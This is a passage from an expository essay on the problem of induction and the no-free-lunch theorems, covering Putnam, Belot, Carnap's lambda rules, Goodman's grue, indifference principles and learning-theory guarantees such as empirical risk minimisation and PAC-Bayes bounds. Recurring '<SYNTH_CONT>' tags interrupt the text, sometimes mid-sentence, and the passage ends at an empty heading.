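The sequence that makes a rule wrong every time can be very simple. Consider the rule that predicts whichever result has been more common so far, and predicts 1 if there is a tie. It starts with a tie and predicts 1, so the first entry must be 0. Now 0 is more common, so the rule predicts 0 and the second entry must be 1. That makes another tie, so the pattern repeats, and the rule is wrong on every entry of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

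Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't help. We can always choose as the next entry a result that the rule gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The probability the rule gives to the actual entry then never rises above 1/2, while another rule with the sequence built in can give every entry a probability of 1.

Putnam added that one can always build a better machine. For example, a new rule can predict the troublesome sequence until the record disagrees with it, then follow the old rule. The new rule is always right on the troublesome sequence. On any other sequence, it departs from the old rule for only a finite number of days, so it does just as well in the long run. But the new rule is also computable, so some other sequence defeats it.

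Each of Putnam's conditions can be met separately. A rule that need not be computable can use a complete list of the computable sequences and always follow the first one that agrees with the record so far. Every wrong sequence ahead of the true one will eventually disagree with the record, and after that the rule makes no more mistakes. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, notes that this strategy always works for a countable family of sequences (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) if we ignore the limits of computation. No program can produce the complete list, though, because the rule would then be computable and Putnam's argument would apply to it. Sterkenburg describes Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which its advocates connect with a preference for simplicity, as an unsuccessful attempt to meet both conditions.

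### Better methods and evil twins

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, extends these arguments to five standards of success. Two apply to learners that predict 0 or 1, and three to forecasters, which give a probability for the next entry. For forecasters, a situation is a *source*, a random process that fixes the chance of each entry given the earlier ones, and a forecaster has to succeed on it with probability 1.

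For each standard, Belot asks whether every method has a better one, meaning one that succeeds in every situation where the first does and in some others.

| Standard | What has to happen in the long run | Does Belot prove that there is always a better method? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction | After some day, every prediction is right | Yes |
| Weak prediction | The proportion of wrong predictions falls to zero | Yes |
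| Strong forecasting | The probabilities of all events, even those about the infinite future, approach the true ones | Yes |
| Ordinary forecasting | The probability for the next entry approaches the true one | No |
| Weak forecasting | The same, except on days that make up a vanishing proportion of the total | No |

If every method has a better one, none is best. In strong forecasting, we can improve on any forecaster by mixing it, with equal weights, with a source it fails to learn. This doesn't carry over to ordinary forecasting. Belot cites an example from Ryabko and Hutter in which a forecaster meets the ordinary standard on some source, but every mixture of it with a certain other forecaster meets only the weak standard there.

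Under all five standards, every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only in situations where the original fails. For 0-or-1 predictions, the twin always predicts the opposite. The majority rule's twin is right every day on the alternating sequence and wrong every day if all the bowls are tasty. For forecasters, the twin gives a probability of 9/10 to the result with the lower probability in the original's forecast, or to either one if there is a tie. The two forecasts always differ by at least 2/5, so they can't both be close to the true probability.

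These results also hold for computable methods. A computable method has a computable evil twin and, under the first three standards, a better computable method. This remains true if we consider only computable sequences and sources.

In Belot's results, unlike in the averaged theorems, some methods succeed in strictly more situations than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this conflicts with the claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

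### How common the failures are

Each of these theorems shows that for any method, there is a situation where it fails and another method succeeds. The theorems don't show whether the method fails in many situations or only in a few odd ones. They also don't imply that some situation defeats every method, since in each of these situations another method succeeds.

Belot argues that failures are "incomparably more common" than successes. For exact prediction, this follows from counting. If a rule succeeds on a sequence, then after some finite beginning the sequence follows the rule's predictions. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the rule succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

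Under the weak standard, a rule succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, so counting doesn't separate success from failure. Belot instead uses meagreness, a notion from topology that can be defined with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding a block of entries of any finite length. A set of sequences is *meagre* if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of the set. The sequences on which a rule weakly succeeds form a meagre set, because at each turn the second player can add enough entries that contradict the rule to make it wrong on at least half of all days so far.

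The set of sources that a forecaster learns is also meagre under all three forecasting standards. Belot acknowledges that this result depends on which sources count as close to one another, and that there are several natural ways to define closeness.

However, a meagre set can still have probability 1. Suppose a kitchen spoils the bowl on day *n* with probability 1/*n*, independently of other days. Spoiled bowls then become rarer over time, and the rule "always tasty" weakly succeeds with probability 1, although the set of sequences on which it does so is meagre. Counting sequences can mislead in the same way, since a single sequence has probability 1 if the kitchen is perfectly reliable. To judge how likely a method is to fail, we need to know something about the kitchen.

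## Why an inductive rule seems either uninformative or arbitrary

Someone who knows nothing about the kitchen still has to decide what to expect of the next bowl. An *inductive rule* takes the cases observed so far and returns predictions, or probabilities, for cases that nobody has observed yet. The record so far leaves open many *continuations*, or complete ways in which the remaining cases could turn out. After ten tasty bowls, for example, the next three days have eight possible continuations. This leads to a dilemma, which we can set out in five premises:

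1. The data are logically consistent with many different continuations.
2. An inductive rule either gives all these continuations equal weight or favours some of them.
3. If it gives them equal weight, its forecast for the unobserved cases is the same whatever the data were, so it learns nothing.
4. If it favours some of them, the data do not supply the reason for doing so.
5. A preference is arbitrary if the data do not supply the reason for it.

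Therefore every inductive rule is either uninformative or arbitrary.

Most writers on induction have stated only parts of this argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald come closest to stating all of it, writing that every data-only algorithm has an inherent bias "that wants justification". They cite computer scientists from Tom Mitchell in 1980 onward for the underlying idea that no purely data-driven method succeeds everywhere. In *Not Bayes*, John Norton argues that any logic of induction must restrict what happens more than logical consistency does. That is close to premise 4, but Norton doesn't infer that the restriction is arbitrary, because he thinks the facts of a domain determine whether a logic applies there.

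A rule can be both uninformative and arbitrary. The rule "always predict tasty" favours one continuation over all the others, and its predictions don't depend on the record.

A statistician might object to premise 4 that data often do favour one hypothesis over another. Ten tasty bowls in a row have a probability of about 35% if the kitchen makes each bowl tasty with probability 9/10, and about 0.1% if that probability is 1/2, so the record favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about 357. But the record equally supports the hypothesis that each bowl is tasty with probability 9/10 for the first ten days and no bowl is tasty afterwards. It can favour one hypothesis over another only if they assign different probabilities to the bowls already observed.

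### Equal weight for every continuation

After ten tasty bowls, half of the possible continuations begin with another tasty bowl. If the continuations all have equal weight, the probability of an eleventh tasty bowl is 1/2, and it would also be 1/2 after ten disgusting ones. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, uses this argument to show that under a uniform prior, each day's outcome is like an independent toss of a fair coin.

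The result is much older than machine learning. In 1854 George Boole considered a bag of balls, each equally likely to be black or white, and concluded that past draws have no effect on what to expect of future ones. This holds only if the bag is so large that the same ball practically never comes up twice. In 1950 Carnap examined the equivalent rule, called c† ("c-dagger"), and rejected it because it amounts to the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Rao, Gordon and Spears, in a passage from *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, describe the uniform prior as the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible".

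Anyone who holds the uniform prior has strong opinions about the record as a whole, even though the prior looks like an expression of ignorance. Over 1,000 days, it gives a probability of more than 99.8% that between 450 and 550 of the bowls are tasty. Schurz points out that, for an infinite record, its holder is certain in advance that the proportion of tasty bowls will converge to one half. The holder is also certain that no program could print the record, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero.

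Unequal weights don't guarantee learning either. If each bowl is independently tasty with a known probability of 9/10, some continuations are far more probable than others, but ten disgusting bowls wouldn't change the forecast for the eleventh. A rule can learn only if its prior makes the probabilities for unobserved bowls depend on the observed ones.

### Carnap's range of rules

The rule that Carnap preferred in 1950, called c*, does learn. With two possible outcomes, it gives an outcome that has occurred *n<sub>i</sub>* times in *n* trials a probability of (*n<sub>i</sub>* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of occurring next. Pierre-Simon Laplace had proposed the same formula long before. In 1952 Carnap placed c* and c† in a continuous range of rules, which differ only in the value of one number, λ (lambda). If there are *k* possible outcomes, the probability that the next one is of kind *i* is

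(*n<sub>i</sub>* + λ/*k*) / (*n* + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency *n<sub>i</sub>*/*n*, which has weight *n*/(*n* + λ), and the even share 1/*k*, which has weight λ/(*n* + λ). With λ = 20, the two have equal weight after twenty bowls. The table gives the probability that the next bowl is tasty if every bowl so far has been tasty.

| λ | After 1 bowl | After 10 bowls | After 1,000 bowls |
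|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| Growing without limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ = 0, the rule uses the observed frequency of tasty bowls as the probability that the next will be tasty, so after a single tasty bowl that probability is 1. With λ = 2 it is Laplace's rule, and as λ grows without limit it approaches c†, which gives the same prediction whatever has been observed.

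A small λ works well if the kitchen nearly always produces the same result, and a large λ works well if its results resemble coin tosses. Ten tasty bowls are some evidence that the kitchen is consistent, but we would need a prior over λ, and a reason for that prior, to say how much.

The choice matters less as the record grows, because any two finite values of λ eventually give nearly the same forecast. This limits how arbitrary the choice can be, but it doesn't help much when the record is short. After ten tasty bowls, someone who chose λ = 1,000 would still give the next bowl a probability of only 0.505 of being tasty.

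The rules also agree in the long run only because they share a further assumption, that only how often each outcome has occurred matters. Suppose the bowls alternate between disgusting and tasty for ten days. Each outcome has occurred five times, so every positive λ gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the next bowl is tasty, but an observer who noticed the alternation would expect a disgusting one.

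### Green and grue

To apply Carnap's formula, we must also decide which outcomes count as the same. Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show why this is difficult. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*.

Suppose we have examined ten emeralds, all before *t*, and all were green. With λ = 2, the formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next emerald is green. But all ten were also grue, so the formula gives the same probability that the next one is grue. If we first examine that emerald after *t*, it is grue only if it is blue, so the same formula and observations give both green and blue a probability of 11/12.

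The rule that we should treat like cases alike doesn't help, because emeralds examined before and after *t* are alike in one respect if they are all green and in another if they are all grue. We might object that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Let *bleen* mean "blue if examined before *t*, and otherwise green". Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", which mentions a time.

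Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". That is a reason to expect people to keep predicting green emeralds, but it is a fact about how people have used words rather than about emeralds. A sceptic can ask why past use should make a word a better guide to the future.

The rival hypothesis can be less odd than "grue". The two rules for oatmeal, "tasty if hot" and "tasty if hot and not reeking", also agree on every observed bowl and disagree on the unobserved ones. Both use ordinary words, so banning artificial words would not decide between them.

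Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle rather than Hume's problem, although Wolpert himself has called them a formal version of Hume's problem. The proof takes a target that the learner predicts well and constructs another that agrees with it on the training data and reverses it everywhere else, so that "for every 'green' concept there is a 'grue' concept". On this reading, the problem is that the same data support too many conclusions rather than none. Lauc also restates the riddle as a theorem that any inductive strategy is right half the time on average over all possible languages.

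Lauc is right about the construction, but the reversed target can serve both Hume's argument and Goodman's. It is a possible world in which the rule fails, as the part of Hume's argument about logic requires, and also a rival pattern that fits the data equally well, as Goodman's argument requires. The restated riddle has the same weakness as the averaged theorems because it gives every language equal weight.

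Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the riddle to be about how to describe induction rather than how to justify it. Even if we knew that extending past patterns is justified, we would not know which patterns to extend. This question does not arise for the theorems, because they cover every rule that turns data into predictions, including rules that nobody would call inductive.

### Whether the uniform prior is neutral

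If every rule that learns must favour some continuations, equal weighting might seem the neutral starting point, and any departure from it would need a defence. Wolpert argued for something like this in 1996. An even average over all possible priors gives the uniform prior, so he called uniform distributions "the average case". He also wrote that people who use a learning algorithm cannot claim a formal justification for it unless they can show that the true prior is one on which the algorithm beats random guessing.

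Rao, Gordon and Spears proposed a different measure of performance that weights each target by its probability of occurring. They found that this expected performance is the same for all algorithms only if the universe has certain symmetries, and they saw no reason to believe in advance that it does. They conjectured that our world has strong regularities, although only further testing of physical theories could show which prior is right.

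According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, critics who answer in this way accept Wolpert's burden of proof without noticing. Anyone who replaces the uniform prior has to justify the new one, and it isn't clear how they could. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden is Wolpert's, and that his appeal to the average over priors only repeats the problem, since that average also gives equal weight to every prior in a large set.

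With a single missing bowl, averaging evenly over its probability *p* of being tasty gives 1/2. But we could also describe the same priors by *p*<sup>2</sup>, the probability that two such bowls in a row would be tasty, and if we average evenly over *p*<sup>2</sup>, the average of *p* is 2/3. So the "average case" depends on how we describe the priors.

Barnard (2011), in *Determination and the no-free-lunch paradox*, treats the theorem as a paradox, meaning a surprising conclusion correctly proved from assumptions that look incontestable. Barnard blames the uniform prior. Other critics had called it unrealistic, but Barnard argues that it conflicts in principle with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). This seems right, at least in the sense that someone with a uniform prior would have no reason to collect examples.

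Wolpert later treated the uniform prior as only a tool for proving results, and wrote in 2021 that it doesn't matter whether that prior is hostile to induction. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it gives up the idea that the uniform prior is a default. In 1992 he had made the more modest claim that we cannot rule out a completely random universe without appealing to experience. That claim is enough for premise 4 of the dilemma.

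### Sequences or frequencies

A common argument for equal weights appeals to the *principle of indifference*. *Normality, Indifference and Induction* (Fry, 2021) states roughly that if your evidence supports neither of two propositions more than the other, you should be equally confident in both. The standard objection is that the resulting weights depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

A ten-day record has 1,024 possible sequences of tasty and disgusting bowls, but only eleven possible totals of tasty bowls, from 0 to 10. We could give every sequence the same probability, or give every total the same probability and divide it equally among the sequences with that total.

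| Event | Equal weight for each sequence | Equal weight for each total |
|---|---|---|
| All ten bowls are tasty | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| One particular sequence with five tasty bowls | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 |
| Exactly five bowls are tasty, in any order | 252/1,024 | 1/11 |
| An eleventh bowl is tasty after ten tasty ones | 1/2 | 11/12 |

The last entry follows from the same method. Over eleven days there are twelve possible totals, so eleven tasty bowls in a row have a probability of 1/12. Dividing this by 1/11, the probability of ten in a row, gives 11/12, as in Laplace's rule.

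The two weightings correspond to different assumptions about the kitchen. Suppose each bowl is tasty with some unknown probability, and we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If that probability is the same every day, each bowl is evidence about it, and every total gets equal weight. If each day has its own separate probability, one bowl is no evidence about the next, and every sequence gets equal weight.

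Schurz concludes that the demand for a "uniform" prior is ambiguous, that there is no objective answer to which version is more natural, and that all priors are subjective and biased in some respect. Wolpert takes Schurz's book to favour equal weight for frequencies, and objects that physics supports equal weight for sequences. In a standard model of a magnet, each of a very large number of atoms points up or down. Physicists treat all the arrangements as equally probable, which makes it nearly certain that about half the atoms point each way. Wolpert says thousands of experiments agree with calculations of this kind.

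But those experiments are evidence about magnets and similar systems. They don't show that we should weight sequences equally before we have any evidence, and they give no particular reason to treat a kitchen like a magnet.

The principle of indifference doesn't tell us how to learn from what we observe, as an example from Fry helps to show. One urn contains ten red, ten blue and ten yellow balls. A second urn contains balls of the same colours in unknown proportions. The principle gives a probability of 1/3 to drawing red from either urn, which is the right first forecast in both cases. Now suppose we draw ten times from each urn, replacing the ball every time, and get red every time. The probability of red stays at 1/3 for the first urn, because we know what is in it, but should clearly rise for the second.

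Philosophers still disagree about whether a better version of the principle exists. Roger White has defended it, but Fry argues that his defence fails, and so does *Impermissive Bayesianism* (Meacham 2013). *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction* (Cariani 2015) accepts that some restricted version must be right, because it explains why a randomly chosen string of letters is unlikely to be the text of *Moby Dick*. In that example, though, we already know that the string was chosen at random, which is information about the process, like knowing the contents of the first urn.

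### Are most sequences friendly to induction?

White (2015) also tried to use indifference to justify induction. *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* starts from a sceptical argument about the reliability of our inductive methods. It seems that we cannot be justified in thinking them reliable without using them, and that using them cannot justify it either. White holds that we can be justified without using them.

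Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, explain the argument with White's story of an apprentice demon who must make a sequence of 0s and 1s that defeats inductive reasoning. Constant and simple alternating sequences won't work, because an inductive reasoner soon predicts them correctly. A sequence with no pattern won't work either, because the reasoner makes no predictions about it and so makes no mistakes. The demon has to build up patterns and then break them, but even a sequence like 0000111100001111 has a larger pattern that the reasoner will eventually notice. So it seems that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly, and that if all sequences are equally likely, induction is more likely to succeed than to fail.

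Schurz replies that the no-free-lunch theorem contradicts this. If a rule makes a definite prediction every day for ten days, its mistakes are distributed across the possible sequences in the same way as for ten missing labels. Every such rule gets at least eight predictions right on 56 of the 1,024 sequences and at most two right on another 56, whether it predicts the more common result so far or the less common one.

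White could answer that a sensible reasoner doesn't have to make a prediction every day. Schurz counts each abstention as half a success, the expected score of a random guess, because otherwise a method could improve its success rate by predicting only in easy cases. The distribution of scores then differs between methods, but each method's average is still one half.

Barnett and Li use a rule they call Fool Me Once to explain where White's intuition goes wrong. The rule predicts 0 every day until a 1 occurs, and then never makes another prediction. A correct prediction scores +1, a mistake scores −1, and making no prediction scores 0. No sequence can bring the rule's total below −1, and a long run of 0s at the start gives it a high score, so it seems to have the same advantage as induction.

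With three days, there are eight possible sequences. The rule scores −1 on each of the four that begin with 1, 0 on each of the two that begin with 01, +1 on 001, and +3 on 000. The total is zero because the rule's small losses on half of the sequences cancel its gains on two others. According to Barnett and Li, induction only seems hard to defeat because it is similarly "shy" and stops making predictions after its own mistakes.

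They also point out that if White's argument worked, gamblers could beat a fair roulette wheel. If a wheel is half red and half black, all sequences of colours are equally likely, yet nobody can make money by extending the patterns in past spins.

Schurz leaves open one version of White's claim, that there are more sequences on which at least one method in some inductive family scores high than sequences on which at least one method in the opposite family does. He suspects that this is false but could not prove it. Even if it were true, it would not help much, because no single method succeeds on every sequence where some member of the family does, and a forecaster has to choose a method before knowing which will succeed.

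The refutation depends on giving every sequence equal weight, as White does. If we instead give equal weight to every long-run frequency, the rule that predicts the more common result is eventually right on three quarters of days, averaged across those frequencies. White's conclusion would then be true, but White would need a reason to prefer that weighting, and indifference alone doesn't provide one.

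### What "arbitrary" means

White once wrote, in a passage Fry quotes, that it would be "unreasonably arbitrary" to put a lot of confidence in some possible arrangements of the stars over others. "Arbitrary" can mean that the data alone don't support a preference, or that no reason of any kind does.

If it has the first meaning, premise 5 is true by definition and the dilemma is sound. But then the dilemma shows only that any rule that learns must assume something the data don't supply. That is a fairly mild conclusion, and it counts no more against Laplace's rule than against the uniform prior, since the data don't require us to weight all continuations equally either.

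A sceptic needs the second meaning, under which premise 5 claims that if these data don't supply a reason for a preference, there is none. This claim has counterexamples. If we know that the kitchen has bought one large sack of oats for the whole month, we have a good reason to expect tomorrow's bowl to resemble today's, and so to use a small λ, even though the purchase isn't part of the record of bowls. Similarly, someone who has inspected a roulette wheel and found it balanced has a good reason to treat all sequences of colours as equally likely.

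Reasons like these may exclude some rules without singling out one. Bayesians represent beliefs by probabilities and update them on new evidence. Meacham describes a debate among them about whether rational people with the same evidence can start from different priors. On the view that they can, we might have no reason to prefer λ = 2 to λ = 3 but excellent reasons to reject λ = 0, which makes us certain after one bowl. The choice between 2 and 3 would be arbitrary but would do little harm, since after ten tasty bowls the forecasts are 0.917 and 0.885.

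The sceptic can still ask why a shared sack of oats should make the bowls alike. Any answer will appeal to other sacks and other meals, and so to further induction, which is the regress Hume described. But that objection applies equally to everything people have learned from experience, including what they know about sacks, roulette wheels and magnets, so it gives no special reason to distrust a forecast about this kitchen.

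## Justifying a learning method relative to its assumptions

Carnap's formula gives no forecast until someone supplies a value for λ. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, which needs only the record of bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many standard learning methods resemble the formula more than the rule, and they base their answer to the no-free-lunch theorems on this difference.

The theorems concern data-only algorithms. A *model-dependent algorithm* also needs a *model* as input. A model here is a stated set of hypotheses or a prior over them, and a *hypothesis* is a candidate function from inputs to labels, such as "tasty if hot". Once the model is chosen, the algorithm and the model together make up a data-only algorithm, so the theorems apply and it does badly in some situation. But if we can prove that the model-dependent algorithm makes good use of whatever model it is given,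 it has what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a *model-relative* justification.

### Local induction

This answer has precedents in philosophy. Hume's argument starts from the claim that all inductive reasoning relies on one principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, Elliott Sober objected in 1988 that Hume commits a quantifier-shift fallacy. Every induction requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions require the same one. For example, a forecast about breakfast may depend on an assumption about a sack of oats, and a forecast about roulette on an assumption about a wheel.

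Samir Okasha made a similar point about rules in 2001. He argued that Hume's sceptical conclusion depends on the idea that induction follows universal rules, and that no such rules exist. Okasha nevertheless accepts Bayesian updating, which looks like a universal rule. He argues that the data alone don't determine what someone should believe after updating, because the result also depends on their prior beliefs. In the terms used here, updating is a model-dependent rule, and the rules he rejects are data-only.

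Norton's *material theory of induction* goes further. It holds that only background facts warrant inductive inferences, and that no formal scheme does, including the Bayesian one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) summarises the three facts that Norton says must hold when we fit a curve to measurements: the assumed pattern of errors is right, the variables suit the domain, and the families of curves we try first correspond to stronger or more probable processes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can't accept the whole theory because they want to justify general-purpose algorithms.

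All three views face the same objection, which Sober himself raised. The local assumptions are empirical, so, like the assumption about the sack, they need support from earlier inductions. Those inductions rest on empirical assumptions of their own, so the justification is an endless regress instead of the circle Hume described.

Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, because induction no longer depends on one enormous, untestable assumption about the world. This view has some merit, since we can open the sack and find that the oats at the bottom are mouldy, but it is hard to say what observation would count against the uniformity of nature. However, the sceptic only needs the demand for reasons never to end, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think Okasha has settled the matter. They think the local view's main advantage is that it fits actual inquiry, where people defend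 particular assumptions and seldom appeal to a general principle of uniformity.

### Minimising errors on the training data

*Empirical risk minimisation* is probably the most standard method in machine learning. It takes a training set and a class *F* of hypotheses, and returns the hypothesis in *F* that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose that *F* contains |*F*| hypotheses and that the *n* examples are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, whatever that distribution is,

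expected risk of the chosen hypothesis ≤ lowest risk in *F* + √(ln|*F*| / (2*n*)).

With a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the last term is √(13.8/20,000), or about 0.026. If the best of the million hypotheses is wrong on 5% of inputs, the chosen one is, on average, wrong on at most 7.6%. The term depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so a billion hypotheses would raise it only to 0.032.

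The proof has to deal with luck. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the training error is an average of *n* independent results, so it is usually close to the risk. But the method picks the hypothesis with the best record out of a million, and part of that record may be luck. Let *G<sub>f</sub>* be the amount by which the training error of hypothesis *f* understates its risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that for any positive number *η*,

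E[exp(*ηnG<sub>f</sub>*)] ≤ exp(*η*<sup>2</sup>*n*/8).

Let *G* be the largest of these gaps in the class. Its exponential is at most the sum of the exponentials of all the gaps, so

E[exp(*ηnG*)] ≤ |*F*| exp(*η*<sup>2</sup>*n*/8).

Now take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so after dividing by *ηn* we have

E[*G*] ≤ ln|*F*|/(*ηn*) + *η*/8.

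The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln|*F*|/*n*), where it equals √(ln|*F*|/(2*n*)). The chosen hypothesis makes no more training errors than the hypothesis with the lowest risk, whose average training error equals its risk. So on average, the risk of the chosen hypothesis exceeds the lowest risk by at most E[*G*].

Anti-minimisation returns the hypothesis with the most training errors. The same proof, with *G<sub>f</sub>* redefined as the amount by which the training error overstates the risk, shows that this hypothesis is on average close to the worst in the class. If the worst of the million is wrong on 90% of inputs, the one anti-minimisation returns is wrong on at least 87.4% on average. So anyone who holds that the two methods are equally justified would have to think that getting nearly the best predictions from a class is no better than getting nearly the worst.

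The guarantee is consistent with the textbook theorem that every learner fails on some distribution where another succeeds. Minimisation over a class *F* can't do much worse than any other method that picks from *F*, so a learner that succeeds where minimisation fails must use a hypothesis outside *F*.

A small gap to the best hypothesis is of little use if the best hypothesis is bad. Suppose *F* contains only "always tasty" and "never tasty". With 10,000 examples, the expected risk is within 0.006 of the best possible in the class, but if half of all bowls are tasty, both hypotheses are wrong half the time. Learning theorists call the risk of the best hypothesis the *approximation error* and the additional risk of the chosen one the *estimation error*, which is the only part the bound limits.

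The training data can at least help reveal a bad class. By a similar argument, there is a 95% probability that all million hypotheses have training errors within 0.03 of their risks, so if every hypothesis in the class is bad, the chosen one will probably have a high training error. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows the name "what you see is what you get" for guarantees of this kind, and warns that they are easy to misread. The 95% is a probability about samples not yet drawn, so it doesn't strictly follow that a particular hypothesis, once chosen, has a 95% probability of having a risk within 0.03 of its training error.

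### Cross-validation and Bayesian learning

Cross-validation takes a list of candidate algorithms as its model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple version that trains each of *m* candidates on the first half of *n* examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the second half. After training, the candidates are *m* fixed hypotheses, so the earlier bound applies with *n*/2 examples. The expected risk is at most that of the best candidate (trained on half the data) plus √(ln *m*/*n*). With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the added term is 0.021.

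By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation does almost as badly as the worst candidate. Wolpert's two candidates are the majority rule and the anti-majority rule. If there are vastly more kinds of bowl than examples, and 90% of bowls are tasty, the majority rule is wrong about 10% of the time and the anti-majority rule about 90%. With 10,000 examples, cross-validation then has an expected risk of at most about 11%, and anti-cross-validation has an expected risk of at least about 89%.

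A Bayesian learner takes a prior as input, and its justification depends on what the prior represents. If the prior represents someone's actual beliefs, that person must, to be consistent, expect the label that is most probable given the data to be a better guess than the opposite label.

Most practitioners choose their priors partly for convenience, so they need a different argument. Many theorems show that, with a suitable prior, the learner's probabilities concentrate around the true distribution if the model contains it. But Grünwald and others have shown that when the model contains only a useful approximation, Bayesian learning can fail however much data arrives. Empirical risk minimisation avoids this problem because it does not rely on any hypothesis in the class being true.

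### Why the theorems and the guarantees are compatible

Wolpert's theorem still seems to contradict the bounds. The theorem implies that minimisation and anti-minimisation with the same class have the same average error, 1/2, under the uniform prior. But the bounds put minimisation near the best hypothesis in the class and anti-minimisation near the worst on *every* distribution, and therefore on average under any prior.

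Wolpert's explanation was that his theorem concerns off-training-set error, while learning theory concerns i.i.d. risk. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the two are often practically the same. They cite a 2006 result by Roos and colleagues for inputs with *m* yes-or-no features, where all 2<sup>*m*</sup> inputs are equally common. With *n* examples, the expected difference between the two measures is at most *n* · 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. For 40 features and a million examples, that is less than one in a million. (For six examples of oatmeal with three features it is 6/8, so the breakfast example is too small to show this.)

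Their explanation is that the best and worst hypotheses hardly differ under the uniform prior. With 40 features, a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, Wolpert's theorem implies that minimisation has an average risk of almost exactly 0.5. This is at most 0.026 above the average risk of the best hypothesis, which must therefore be at least about 0.474. By the same reasoning, the worst hypothesis has an average risk of at most about 0.526. Both bounds therefore hold, but they only limit the distance to hypotheses that are almost useless.

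If a coin toss decides each of the 2<sup>40</sup> labels, any fixed hypothesis is wrong on almost exactly half of them, because there are about a trillion tosses. Even the best hypothesis in any class of a million chosen before the tosses is wrong, on average, on more than 49.999% of inputs, which is barely better than guessing.

A version of the puzzle remains without the prior. Wolpert's theorem implies that on some targets anti-minimisation is better than a coin toss and minimisation is not. The bounds imply that, for such a target in the same example, all million hypotheses must have risks between about 0.474 and 0.526. More generally, anti-minimisation can have a lower expected risk than minimisation only if the risks of the best and worst hypotheses in the class differ by less than 0.053.

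So the two methods are interchangeable only when the class is nearly worthless for the problem. Anyone with reason to think their class contains a good hypothesis also has reason to prefer minimisation.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bound for minimisation treats all the hypotheses in the class alike. *PAC-Bayes* bounds let us favour some of them. Before seeing any data, we give each hypothesis *h* a weight *w*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In a simple version that Sterkenburg discusses, the guarantee for each hypothesis then depends on its own weight. If we want the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − *δ*, we can divide the permitted failure probability *δ* among the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all the hypotheses at once,

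risk of *h* ≤ training error of *h* + √(ln(1/(*w*(*h*)*δ*)) / (2*n*)).

The table gives the last term, the penalty, for 10,000 examples and a probability of 95%.

| Weight of the hypothesis | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.029 |
| 10<sup>−100</sup> | 0.108 |
| 2<sup>−10,000</sup> | 0.589 |

Even if a hypothesis with the last of these weights fit all 10,000 examples perfectly, the bound would still allow a risk of 58.9%, which is worse than a coin toss. The bound is informative only if the prior gives a reasonably high weight to some hypothesis that turns out to have a low training error. More general PAC-Bayes bounds apply to predictors that choose a hypothesis at random, using weights updated on the data. The penalty in these bounds grows with the distance between the updated weights and the original ones.

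Unlike the usual Bayesian guarantees, these bounds don't require the prior to be correct. If the prior is badly chosen, the bound is still true, but useless. For example, if we give equal weight to every possible function on 2<sup>*m*</sup> inputs, the penalty stays above 1/2 until there are about 1.4 times as many examples as inputs, which is 1.5 trillion examples for 40 features.

The weights must not depend on the data. If they did, we could choose a function that fits the training set perfectly and give it a weight of 1/2. The penalty would look small, but the proof would no longer apply. Apart from this restriction, any hypothesis can be given a high weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, write that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". Giving "all emeralds are grue" a high weight in advance provides just as strong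 a guarantee for it as the same weight would for "all emeralds are green", provided that the training and test emeralds come from the same distribution.

It can still be sensible to favour a hypothesis without being confident in it. Suppose we give one hypothesis in a class of about a million a weight of 1/2 and divide the other half equally among the rest. The penalty for the favourite falls from 0.029 to 0.014, while the penalty for each of the others rises by only about 0.0006. Grünwald calls this *luckiness*, because we gain a lot if the favourite fits and lose little if it doesn't. Sterkenburg adds that we can usually tell which has happened, since we can see both the training errors and the penalties. If the lowest sum of the two is still high, we can choose another model.

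### What the justification leaves open

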